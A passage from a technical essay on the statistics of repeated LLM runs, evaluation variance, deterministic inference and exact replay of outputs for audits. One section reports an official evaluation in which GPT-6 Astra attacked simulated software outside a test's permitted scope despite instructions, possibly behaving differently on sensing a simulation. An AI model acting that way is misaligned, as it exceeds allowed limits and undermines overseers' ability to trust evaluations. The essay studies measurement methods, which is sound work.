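
If the investigator runs the prompt 100 times and gets three insults, the Wilson interval for the insult rate is about 1.0 to 8.5 percent. This interval is an approximation that stays accurate for small counts. The simpler textbook formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors from the observed rate, would give −0.3 to 6.3 percent, but a rate can't be negative.

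Runs without insults also put an upper limit on the likely insult rate. If the true rate were 5 percent, the chance of *n* clean runs would be 0.95 to the power of *n*, which first falls below 5 percent at 59 runs. So 59 clean runs exclude a rate of 5 percent or more at 95 percent confidence. Excluding a rate of 1 percent takes 299 clean runs, and excluding 0.1 percent takes 2,995. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean runs exclude rates above about 3/*n*. A shop with a million such requests a month could pass the 59-run test and still send tens of thousands of insults.

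These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the conditions stay the same. If a service stored its first response and sent it again each time, 100 runs would provide no more information than one. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists silent model updates as one cause of differences between runs of the same prompt. If an update happened partway through a test, the measured rate would mix the rates of two models.

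### Outputs that someone noticed

The interval for a single run also assumes that the investigator chose the run before seeing the result. In practice, people ask about an output because it surprised somebody. Suppose 1,000 customers sent the same complaint and only the one who got an insult posted a screenshot. The chance of at least one insult in 1,000 runs is $1-(1-p)^{1000}$, which reaches 2.5 percent when *p* is about 1 in 40,000. The screenshot therefore excludes only rates below about 1 in 40,000, whereas a run chosen in advance would exclude rates below 1 in 40.

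Readers of the post rarely know how many people tried the prompt, but they can avoid this problem by running the prompt again, say 100 times, and leaving the original output out of the count. Someone with access to the records can instead review every run in the set that produced the striking output. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described an incident in its cybersecurity tests, it reported a total of 122 runs of seven models. That averages only 17 runs per model, and 17 runs without an incident would still be compatible with a rate of up to 16 percent.

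Selection also affects good results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* takes its headline from the fastest of 12 attempts, while the median took about 15 hours. The model succeeded in all 12, which rules out success rates below 73 percent. Its success was therefore no accident, but the five-hour time is a poor guide to how long it usually takes.

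Fresh runs of a prompt correct for having picked an unusual output, but not for having picked an unusual prompt. If a customer tried 50 wordings and only the last produced an insult, 100 fresh runs of that wording would correctly measure how often it produces insults but provide almost no information about the other 49.

### One prompt or many

People who call a model rude usually mean that it is rude in response to many prompts. That tendency is an average of rates over some population of prompts, such as all the complaints a shop receives. If an investigator picks *m* prompts at random from the population and runs each one *k* times, the variance of the measured average is

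$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{k}\right)$$

The between-prompt variance, $\sigma_b^2$, measures how much the rate, *p*, differs from one prompt to another. The within-prompt variance, the average of *p*(1−*p*), comes from chance differences between runs of the same prompt. Increasing *k*, the number of runs per prompt, reduces only the within-prompt term, so more runs of one prompt can't show that a tendency is general.

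Suppose the assistant offers a refund in 10 percent of runs for half of all complaints and in 50 percent for the other half, so the average is 30 percent. The between-prompt variance is 0.04 and the average of *p*(1−*p*) is 0.17. An investigator who can afford 1,000 runs could divide them in several ways:

| Prompts | Runs of each prompt | Standard error of the average (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
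| 1 | 1,000 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |

With a single prompt, the investigator would measure a rate very close to either 10 or 50 percent. An interval based on those 1,000 runs would be only a few points wide and would miss the true average in both cases.

The formula is a standard statistical result, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied it to tests of language models. In his example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 100 percent across the questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half. More repetitions can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

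Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both components on 99 recent programming problems. They tested 16 models with two prompt templates and ran each problem five times, at a temperature of 0.3 where the service allowed it. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80 percent of the problems. Results therefore varied little between runs, and for the median model even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14 percent.

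The right interval also depends on whether the investigator wants to predict results on new problems or on the same ones. When Zhou and colleagues treated all 495 runs of a model as independent, the interval was half as wide as it should have been for new problems, because five runs of one problem are not five independent pieces of evidence about others. For the same 99 problems, it was twice as wide as necessary, because it included known differences in difficulty as uncertainty. These ratios come from one benchmark with many very easy and very hard problems, run at a low temperature. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), which collected 12,000 answers about new uses for plastic bottles, differences between runs accounted for 11 to 34 percent of the total variance.

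For a fixed number of runs, one run per prompt gives the most precise average, as in the refund example. But it can't distinguish a model that offers a refund in 30 percent of runs whatever the complaint from one that always offers a refund for 30 percent of complaints and never for the rest. Both would score about 30 percent. If a customer who got a refund sent the same complaint again, the first model would have a 30 percent chance of offering another refund, while the second would always offer one. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot test with two or three runs per problem, which is enough to reveal the difference.

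As in the comparison of number formats, a stable average can hide unstable individual results. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined a language model that judges other models' answers. Repeating the evaluation with nothing changed moved the total score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2 percent of prompts. The second figure is the one that matters to someone relying on a single verdict. The repeat also provides a baseline for testing changes to the instructions. When the model was asked only for a label, the share of prompts with changed outcomes was 28.2 percentage points higher than in the unchanged repeat, so chance alone doesn't explain the effect.

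A sample of prompts supports a general claim only about the population it came from. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), reworded versions of a prompt must keep the task and the answer format the same, or the results will mix several dispositions. It adds that averaging over more prompts and runs doesn't remove the effects of the temperature, the model or the scoring method, so researchers should report how the result changes with them. The same limit applies when a test finds no failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, states in its change log that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

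### What temperature zero leaves out

Setting the temperature to zero may not reveal the answer a model is most likely to give, though testers sometimes do this on the assumption that sampling adds noise to a definite opinion. Suppose a user asks whether a contract is valid, and the model's response can begin in three ways, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The first opening always leads to "no" and the other two always lead to "yes". At temperature zero, decoding is greedy, so the model always picks the first opening and answers "no". At temperature 1, it answers "yes" 60 percent of the time.

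Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so it can miss the most likely final answer. In the example, "yes" is more likely overall, but greedy decoding gives "no" because the probability of "yes" is split between two openings. If the operator runs the service at temperature zero, users get "no" too, and a greedy test is appropriate. If the service samples at temperature 1, the test gives the answer that users get less often.

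Miller warns against lowering the temperature to make scores less noisy. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its probability of being right is spread evenly across questions between one third and one. Its expected score is 67 percent at temperature 1. At temperature zero, it is always right on the questions where that probability was above one half and always wrong on the others, so its score rises to 75 percent even though the model has not changed.

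If the probabilities are instead spread evenly from zero to one, greedy decoding keeps the expected score at 50 percent but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. One sampled answer per question would also have a total variance of 1/4 (1/12 from the questions and 1/6 from the draws). Greedy decoding is therefore no more precise than a single sample, and repeated runs can't improve its estimate.

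In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against deterministic inference. They regard a language model as a distribution over texts and argue that reducing it to one output per prompt hides its uncertainty, closes off alternative lines of reasoning and makes some abilities disappear from measurements. In their view, relying on single outputs also leads to underestimating risk, because rare harmful outputs appear only in tests with many samples and many variations of the prompt.

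The claim about risk is correct for rare behaviour that begins with a lower-ranked token, because greedy decoding never selects that token. But greedy decoding can also exaggerate risk when the behaviour lies on the path of top-ranked tokens. If the 40 percent opening in the contract example had led to something harmful, a greedy test would have found harm in every run.

Part of their evidence concerns prompts rather than sampling. They report that models which look reliable on standard prompts often fail when the instructions are paraphrased or reordered. A tester could find such failures even with greedy decoding, by trying many paraphrases.

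Joshi and colleagues' main criticism is also slightly misplaced. It is directed at Thinking Machines' work on batch-invariant programs, which remove rounding differences but still allow sampling. A tester could run them at temperature 1 with 1,000 different seeds, get 1,000 varied responses, and still repeat any one of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues make most of the necessary distinctions themselves, separating bitwise determinism (identical outputs) from distributional reproducibility (stable frequencies of outcomes) and semantic stability (stable meaning). They also accept that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging and some audits. Their argument works against testing with one greedy output per prompt, which is common, but deterministic inference doesn't require it.

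### Agents that repeat the same task

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, and chance can affect every step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's results vary on an unchanged test. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software. The agent has to fix each problem, and automated tests check the fix. They combined three models (Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming; and Mistral's Devstral-2) with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Each combination attempted the whole set ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature the model's developers suggest, making 60,000 attempts in total.

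The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, a researcher needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. If a developer runs each version once and reports a 2-point gain, there may be no real improvement.

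These figures describe variation on the same 500 tasks. They leave out the variance between tasks, so the uncertainty about how an agent would do on new software problems is larger.

Temperature zero did not make the scores more stable. Bjarnason and colleagues found slightly larger standard deviations in some configurations, although a standard deviation estimated from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter. Rounding, which also moved the scores of smaller models between hardware setups, is one likely cause of the remaining variation, and tools that respond differently from run to run may be another. Temperature zero did lower one model's score. On the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4 percent at temperature zero, while Devstral-2 scored almost the same at both of its settings. A tester who took the temperature-zero score as DeepSWE-preview's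 true ability would have underestimated its usual performance by about a third.

Averages again hide differences between tasks. On the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of the tasks in an average run. It had a 15.5 percent chance of solving a task in all five attempts and a 52.9 percent chance of solving it at least once. The difference implies that about 37 percent of tasks would have mixed results over five attempts, compared with 20 percent of the short programming problems that Zhou and colleagues used. On tasks with mixed results, one success or failure is weak evidence of what the agent usually does.

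The researchers also looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview on the simpler scaffold, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at its suggested temperature of 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. At either temperature, the runs diverged within roughly the first 1 percent of the agent's work.

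In one pair of greedy runs, Qwen3-32B had to change part of Django, a tool for building websites. The two outputs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The "search" run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The "check" run searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

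Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference that grew into opposite outcomes. The order of events fits that account, but two runs can't show that the words at token 94 decided the result. Perhaps the model succeeds in half of all runs after either phrase, and a much later draw decided the outcome. Generating many continuations from each phrase, as in the blackmail study, would show whether the phrase affects how often the model succeeds.

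### An official rate for unwanted behaviour

On 28 September 2026, AISI published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra that reports how often the agent showed unwanted behaviour over repeated runs. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model attacked simulated software outside the permitted scope of a security test and completed the attack in 29.2 percent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

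A behaviour that appears in nearly three runs out of ten is not an accident under the conditions tested, but those conditions are essential to the result. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. When the model asked for permission, which it often did, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. When the testers rewrote the instructions to state more clearly what was in scope, the model still occasionally completed attacks, so the behaviour didn't depend entirely on one ambiguous wording.

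Help Net Security gives percentages but not the number of runs, which affects their precision. If each model had 48 runs, for example, 14 attacks would give a rate of 29.2 percent, with a Wilson interval from 18 to 43 percent. The same rate over 480 runs would give an interval from 25 to 33 percent. The number of runs matters even more when the result is "none". Zero attacks in 48 runs would be compatible with a rate of up to 6 percent, close to the rate measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would not establish that GPT-5.5 lacked the tendency.

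### A judge puts one question to chatbots repeatedly

Judge Newsom, an American appeals judge, met the same problem when he used chatbots to interpret the phrase "physically restrained". Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber physically restrained someone. In *United States of America versus Joseph Deleon* (2024), a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter, apparently without touching him. Judge Rosenbaum, writing for the federal appeals court, held that its earlier decisions required the increase. Newsom agreed that they did, but argued in a concurring opinion that those decisions had misread the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

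Newsom asked ChatGPT and Claude, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" because he knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase. Claude's answer was slightly different when he asked it again, and he worried that the model might have no accurate prediction about how people use the phrase. He had asked the second time in the same chat, so the earlier exchange may have influenced the answer, as he later noted. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, in a new chat each time.

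The 30 answers varied in length, structure and examples, but in Newsom's reading they all defined restraint as the use of tangible force, through bodily contact or an object. Every answer from ChatGPT and Claude referred to physical force, physical means or physical barriers. Gemini sometimes conveyed the idea only through examples such as tying or holding someone.

The first of Newsom's two conclusions from the variation, that chatbots vary their wording by design, is correct. His procedure also sensibly separated wording from substance. For each model, ten matching answers out of ten exclude a rate below 69 percent for the shared definition, so a different definition could still appear in as many as three runs out of ten. The results are reasonable evidence that the definition was typical of each model's answers to this question, but not that each model would nearly always give it.

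His second conclusion was that the variation makes the models more useful, because it resembles the variety of answers he would get from people in the street. This comparison is weaker. People in a survey differ because they learned the language separately, whereas ten runs of one model are draws from a single distribution. That distribution comes partly from many people's writing, but its spread also depends on the temperature. A higher setting would have produced more disagreement without any change in how Americans speak. Agreement between runs therefore measures how stable a model's answer is, but separate evidence is needed to show that the answer describes English accurately.

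All 30 runs also used the same question, which asked for a definition, so they measure only how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Newsom mentions other researchers who asked chatbots to apply a legal phrase to the facts of a case. The models might have disagreed more if asked whether a cashier held at gunpoint was physically restrained. Running several wordings of both questions a few times each would have tested the conclusion better than repeating the definition question more times.

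A law clerk also put the original question to an OpenAI model at temperature zero, using the company's Playground, a website with adjustable settings. Newsom thought this came a little closer to the model's "best guess". The answer largely matched the others, but it added that restraint works through physical measures "rather than verbal commands or psychological tactics". This distinction matters to the dispute because the robber controlled the cashier with a threat.

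None of ChatGPT's ten sampled answers contains the contrast. This is compatible with the contrast appearing in up to 26 percent of answers, so greedy decoding may have turned an occasional addition into the only answer. The Playground may also have used a different model version or different hidden instructions from the chatbot. Running the same Playground model repeatedly at temperature 1 and counting how often the contrast appears would help distinguish these explanations.

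## Can an auditor regenerate a past output exactly?

A replay runs one recorded request again to obtain the identical output, whereas repeated runs show how often a model gives a certain kind of answer. A replay can succeed if the operator used deterministic software when the model first produced the output and recorded everything that entered the computation. Outsiders can rarely replay the output of a commercial service because they lack most of that information.

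### What an exact replay needs

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | An update changes the weights behind the same product name, and a compressed copy of a model computes different logits. |
| Complete input, as tokens | Hidden instructions, retrieved documents and an inserted date all affect the logits, and software can divide the same text into tokens in more than one way. |
| Sampler settings and code | Temperature, cut-offs and penalties shape the distribution, and the code determines how a random number selects a token. |
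| Seed or generator state | It fixes the random draws. |
| Number format | BF16, FP16 and FP32 round differently. |
| Software version | A new version may divide the same sum in another way. |
| Type and number of chips | Both affect the order of addition, and chip generations also round differently. |
| Batch and cache conditions | They affect how the server groups the terms of its sums. |
| Tool results, for agents | They become part of the input for every later step. |

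Two samplers with the same settings can still produce different text. Exact ties between logits are common in BF16, so the rule for breaking them can change which word is chosen. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sampler in SGLang, an open-source serving program like vLLM, takes the first of the tied tokens. A program that took the last one would produce a different text from identical logits.

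A vLLM request without a seed draws from a shared stream of random numbers, so to repeat its draws an auditor would need the generator's state at the moment the request ran. An operator can avoid this by giving each request a randomly chosen seed and storing it. Responses remain as varied as before, and the auditor can repeat the random draws behind any of them.

The batch is the hardest item to reconstruct. A busy server can change the batch at every token, as requests arrive and finish, so a 500-token response may depend on a sequence of 500 batch sizes. Gond and colleagues observe that most GPU programs treat all inputs of the same shape alike, so a request's result depends on the size of the batch but not on what the other requests contain. In principle, an operator could log only the batch sizes, and an auditor could substitute dummy text for the other users' requests.

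This shortcut doesn't always work. One common method of summing results across GPUs adds them in an order that depends on a token's position in the batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, the content of the other requests in the batch also determines how many tokens reach each expert, and therefore the shape of that expert's computation.

Agents are harder to replay because their outputs also depend on tool results. If a shop's assistant looked up an order before refusing a refund, the order database may have changed since, and a replay with live tools could even issue a refund. The auditor therefore has to supply the recorded tool results, which work only as long as the replay issues the same commands. In the Django example, one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory, so the first run's record has no result for the second run's command.

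### Making results independent of the batch

Engineers have developed several ways to stop the batch from affecting a response, but an auditor can rely on them to regenerate an output exactly only if the operator was using one when the model produced the original. If the operator wasn't, an auditor who reruns the request on a deterministic server will get the same text every time, but that text may differ from the original, which came from a different calculation.

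Thinking Machines' batch-invariant programs fix the order of addition in normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that involve long sums. For matrix multiplication, they divide the work in the same way for every batch size, even when this leaves part of the chip idle. Thinking Machines reports that this is about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on an H100 chip, where the batch-invariant program reached at most 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard one.

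Attention needs a different solution, because the model may have to combine information from thousands of earlier tokens. A server normally splits these tokens evenly into as many pieces as it needs to keep its cores busy. It might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 in one batch and five pieces of 200 in another, which changes the rounding. The batch-invariant program fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number, so it always splits 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

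The server must also divide long prompts consistently. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts on a server that processes at most 8,192 tokens at a time. Ordinary SGLang would process the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the length of one user's prompt would determine where the server cut another's. The deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens, so it doesn't split the pieces that the attention program processes.

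These programs made all the Feynman responses identical, but they slow generation. In Thinking Machines' speed test, an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention program. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to 34 percent in SGLang with two of its attention programs, although the slowdown ranged from 24 to 46 percent in individual tests. LMSYS still recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

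In SGLang, one request that requires a deterministic result can slow down all the others in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together and generated 931 tokens per second in ordinary mode. When one of the eleven required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower programs, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. An operator who needs replay for a few sensitive decisions would therefore slow down the rest of the service, unless those decisions ran on a separate server.

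### Computing with more digits

Another approach is to make rounding differences so small that they almost never change a word. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports results from a single greedy run, but say it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before the multiplication. It uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32.

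With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 percent of MATH500 problems produced diverging responses, almost as few as with full FP32. The comparison covered different batch sizes and GPU configurations, so higher precision also helps when the auditor's hardware differs from the operator's. Batch-invariant programs do not guarantee matching outputs in that case. But an auditor who used LayerCast would still occasionally fail to regenerate an output exactly.

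The slowdown can be much more than twofold. Chu and colleagues found that models with 7 to 14 billion parameters took about four and a half times as long with LayerCast as in BF16 on an A6000, an NVIDIA workstation chip.

### Checking tokens after generating them

LLM-42, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, lets the server generate tokens normally and corrects the few that rounding has changed. After a set number of tokens, the server processes them again in a group of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. If the two results agree, it releases the tokens to the user. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, and generates the rest again. It also replaces the stored intermediate results, which would carry rounding differences into later tokens if left in place.

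Checking tokens is more efficient than generating them because the server can process many known tokens at once. Larger groups of tokens make each check more efficient but waste more work when a token fails the check. In a test by Gond and colleagues, the server regenerated about 7 percent of tokens with groups of 32 and 46 percent with groups of 256, so they check small groups from several requests together.

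An operator can switch LLM-42 on for individual requests. In the test with eleven requests, one of them deterministic, it generated 911 tokens per second, more than twice as many as SGLang's deterministic mode. The advantage is smaller when all requests must be deterministic, and on one set of chatbot conversations LLM-42 was 6 percent slower than SGLang's mode. These tests used a single model with 8 billion parameters.

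Chu and colleagues' method, MarginGate, checks a token only when the gap between the top two candidates is small. For each model, they raised the gap threshold until every response in their test matched a deterministic reference. The table shows how much longer MarginGate took than ordinary BF16 generation, in batches of eight.

| Model | Tokens checked by MarginGate | Extra time, MarginGate | Extra time, LLM-42 |
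|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.9% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.6% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

For the reasoning model in the last row, checking selected tokens took longer than checking all of them, partly because the prototype has to restart generation after each correction. A version built into the serving program could avoid these restarts. The model also needed a threshold of 16, so MarginGate checked half of its tokens.

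Nearly all these checks are precautionary. Chu and colleagues simulated a checker that knew in advance where the flips would occur, and it needed only 0.9 to 2.4 corrections per response in the four models they tried. For Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold of 0.5 would check 4 percent of tokens and make 97.5 percent of responses match, but catching the last few flips so that every response matched took a threshold of 4 and more than four times as many checks.

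The "100 percent" is also a test result, not a guarantee. The reported match rates are all multiples of 1/120, so each probably rests on 120 responses. If these are independent, 120 matches rule out a failure rate above about 2.5 percent, but they would be unsurprising if the rate were 1 percent. MarginGate covers only greedy decoding and models without mixture-of-experts layers, whereas LLM-42 can work with random sampling if the sampler uses a seed.

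### Training a model to have fewer near-ties

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to reduce the problem in the model itself, so that the server would need no extra computation. They fine-tuned a model with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; m - (z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual training loss, which is low when the model gives the correct next token a high probability, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two highest logits. The second term penalises any gap between them smaller than *m*, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty widens the gap between the model's top two tokens, whether or not the top one is correct.

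They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same school mathematics problems, using a model with half a billion parameters. The share of responses that differed between batch sizes of 1 and 32 fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent. Accuracy fell from 35.9 to 33.1 percent, a drop unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.023). The benefit did not carry over to programming problems.

Flips became rarer, but the remaining ones occurred at gaps as large as before, so a check for near-ties would need roughly the same threshold. A 38 percent failure rate is still far too high for an auditor, and the method can't help with outputs that an earlier version of the model already produced.

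### The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang

By default, vLLM does not guarantee reproducible results. According to the *Reproducibility* page of its documentation, someone who runs a fixed set of prompts offline can either make the scheduling deterministic or turn on batch invariance, while a server that takes live requests can only use batch invariance. Either way, results are guaranteed to be reproducible only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM, so an operator who wants to replay outputs after an upgrade has to keep the old software and compatible machines.

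An auditor may be unable to regenerate older outputs exactly. An earlier version of vLLM's page ruled out reproducibility for live servers altogether, on the grounds that deterministic scheduling was almost impossible there.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the mode as a beta feature. It supports NVIDIA chips from the A100 generation onwards, AMD's Instinct series and Intel's XPUs. In an earlier version, the mode required an NVIDIA chip of the H100 generation or newer. The developers have tested it on many models, including large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

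Large models run on several GPUs, which each compute part of a sum and then combine their results. vLLM's batch-invariant mode combines them in a fixed order. The only stated exception is data whose size is not a multiple of 16 bytes, which does not affect any of the tested models. In 2025, LMSYS reported that SGLang was deterministic on one or two GPUs but needed changes to be deterministic on more. Two partial results have the same sum in either order, because *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* even in floating-point arithmetic, but the sum of three or more can depend on how they are grouped.

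Even with a fixed order of addition, eight GPUs can give a different result from two, because each GPU computes a different part of the sum. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* calls this an open problem that batch-invariant programs had not solved, and proposes a method for it. Until serving programs support such a method, an auditor should use the same number of GPUs as the operator.

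SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists attention programs for NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Ascend chips, but doesn't specify how many GPUs deterministic mode supports. Some combinations have limits. For example, with FlashInfer, one of the programs for NVIDIA chips, deterministic mode cannot reuse stored results for prompts that begin with the same text.

SGLang's deterministic mode also works with random sampling, and gives every request the seed 42 unless the user chooses another. This default makes outputs easier to replay, but it can mislead an investigator who is measuring how often the model gives a particular answer. An investigator who sent the same prompt 100 times without changing the seed would get 100 copies of one sample and might conclude that the model always gives that answer.

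A deterministic mode can also contain bugs. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a blog post by the software engineer monishver11, describes a vLLM test that compared two methods of greedy generation with batch invariance switched on. The outputs should have been identical, but the test sometimes failed on L4 chips, though it passed on other hardware. An operator who plans to rely on replay should therefore test it regularly on the actual servers, under realistic traffic.

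### What commercial interfaces allow

Customers of a commercial service control very few of the items in the first table. OpenAI added a seed setting to its interface in November 2023, but promised only a best effort at repeatable results. Responses also included a fingerprint, a code that changes when the company changes the serving configuration. Customers can detect such a change by comparing the fingerprints of two responses, but responses with matching fingerprints may still have been processed in different batches.

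Reasoning models gave customers less control. OpenAI's first reasoning models, in 2024, fixed the temperature at 1 and did not return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities). DeepSeek's reasoning model ignored the temperature setting, as in the economics exam experiment. Without log-probabilities, a customer who gets a different text can't check whether the two runs diverged at a near-tie between tokens.

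These settings vary by model and change over time, so a customer who expects to need a replay should save the provider's documentation along with the output. The provider is much better placed to replay an output because it has the weights, the hidden instructions and the serving software. An outside auditor will usually need the provider to run the replay or grant access to the system.

### What European rules require

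Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, so the duty would cover the system that rejected the applicant in the earlier example. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Under the amended timetable, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

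Article 12 does not mention seeds, batches or number formats, and it does not require anyone to be able to regenerate an output. It specifies log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A log that records the applicant's documents, the model's answer and the time could meet the purpose of the article without allowing an exact replay.

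The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to make their evaluations reproducible, meaning that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. This applies to test results, and two evaluations can agree closely on a failure rate without sharing any identical responses. Neither the article nor the code requires exact replay.

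### What a replay proves

A successful replay shows that the recorded conditions are enough to produce the output. The auditor can then change one condition at a time, such as the applicant's name, and compute what the same software would have produced with the same random numbers.

Regenerating an output exactly does not show that the output was typical. Suppose a shop's chatbot insults customers in 1 percent of runs with a certain prompt, and the operator has recorded the seed of one such run. A deterministic server will produce the insult every time it runs the prompt with that seed. A lawyer could truthfully tell a court that the chatbot had insulted the customer in 1,000 replays out of 1,000, but every replay repeats the same random draw. Estimating the 1 percent rate would require runs with many other seeds.

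A match also does not always confirm that the record describes what happened. If the model answers "yes" with a probability of 99 percent, almost any seed will reproduce that answer. Matching a long text is much stronger evidence. The 200-token response with a total surprisal of 60 nats had a probability of about 1 in 10^26, so an unrelated seed would practically never reproduce it.

This argument requires an independent copy of the text, such as the customer's own screenshot, because an operator who controls the whole record could fabricate one that passes the test. For example, if the shop's assistant refuses a refund in 70 percent of runs, an operator who wanted to deny offering one could try new seeds until the assistant refused, usually within two attempts, and file that run as the original. A replay would then reproduce the refusal. To prevent this, the operator would have to commit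 to the seed before the run or deposit each record with a third party as soon as the response was complete.

A failed replay shows that at least one relevant condition differed, but not which one. The record may be false, or it may be accurate but omit the batch sizes. The failure is stronger evidence against the record if accurate records rarely fail to replay. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's ordinary fine-tuned model, 53.8 percent of responses changed with the batch. If accurate records failed at that rate and false ones always failed, a failure would multiply the odds that the record was false by only 1.9 (1 divided by 0.538). If the operator had used a deterministic mode in which accurate records failed once in 1,000 replays, the same failure would multiply the odds by 1,000.

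## Did the stated model, working as intended, produce the output?

A replay can also fail because the original server didn't run the stated model correctly. Suppose an auditor reruns the request that led to the shop chatbot's insult, using the recorded seed, and gets a polite answer. The original server may have run a compressed copy of the model or a different model, or its sampler may have had a bug. In that case, the insult may not reflect the stated model's disposition or an unlucky draw, and repeated runs on a working server would measure a different system from the one that produced the insult.

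Compression, which engineers call quantization, stores a model's weights or intermediate results in fewer bits to save memory and time. Many providers compress models openly, so compression is a fault only if the provider claims to run the uncompressed version.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the details:

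| Fault | Models affected | Hardware | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Several platforms | From 5 August; Anthropic began deploying the fix on 4 September |
| Unlikely tokens got a high probability | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Google's TPU chips | 25 August to 2 September |
| The most likely token dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Google's TPU chips | Late August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) |

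Anthropic also runs Claude on chips from NVIDIA and Amazon, so during the TPU faults the same prompt could get a sound or a faulty answer depending on which chip processed it.

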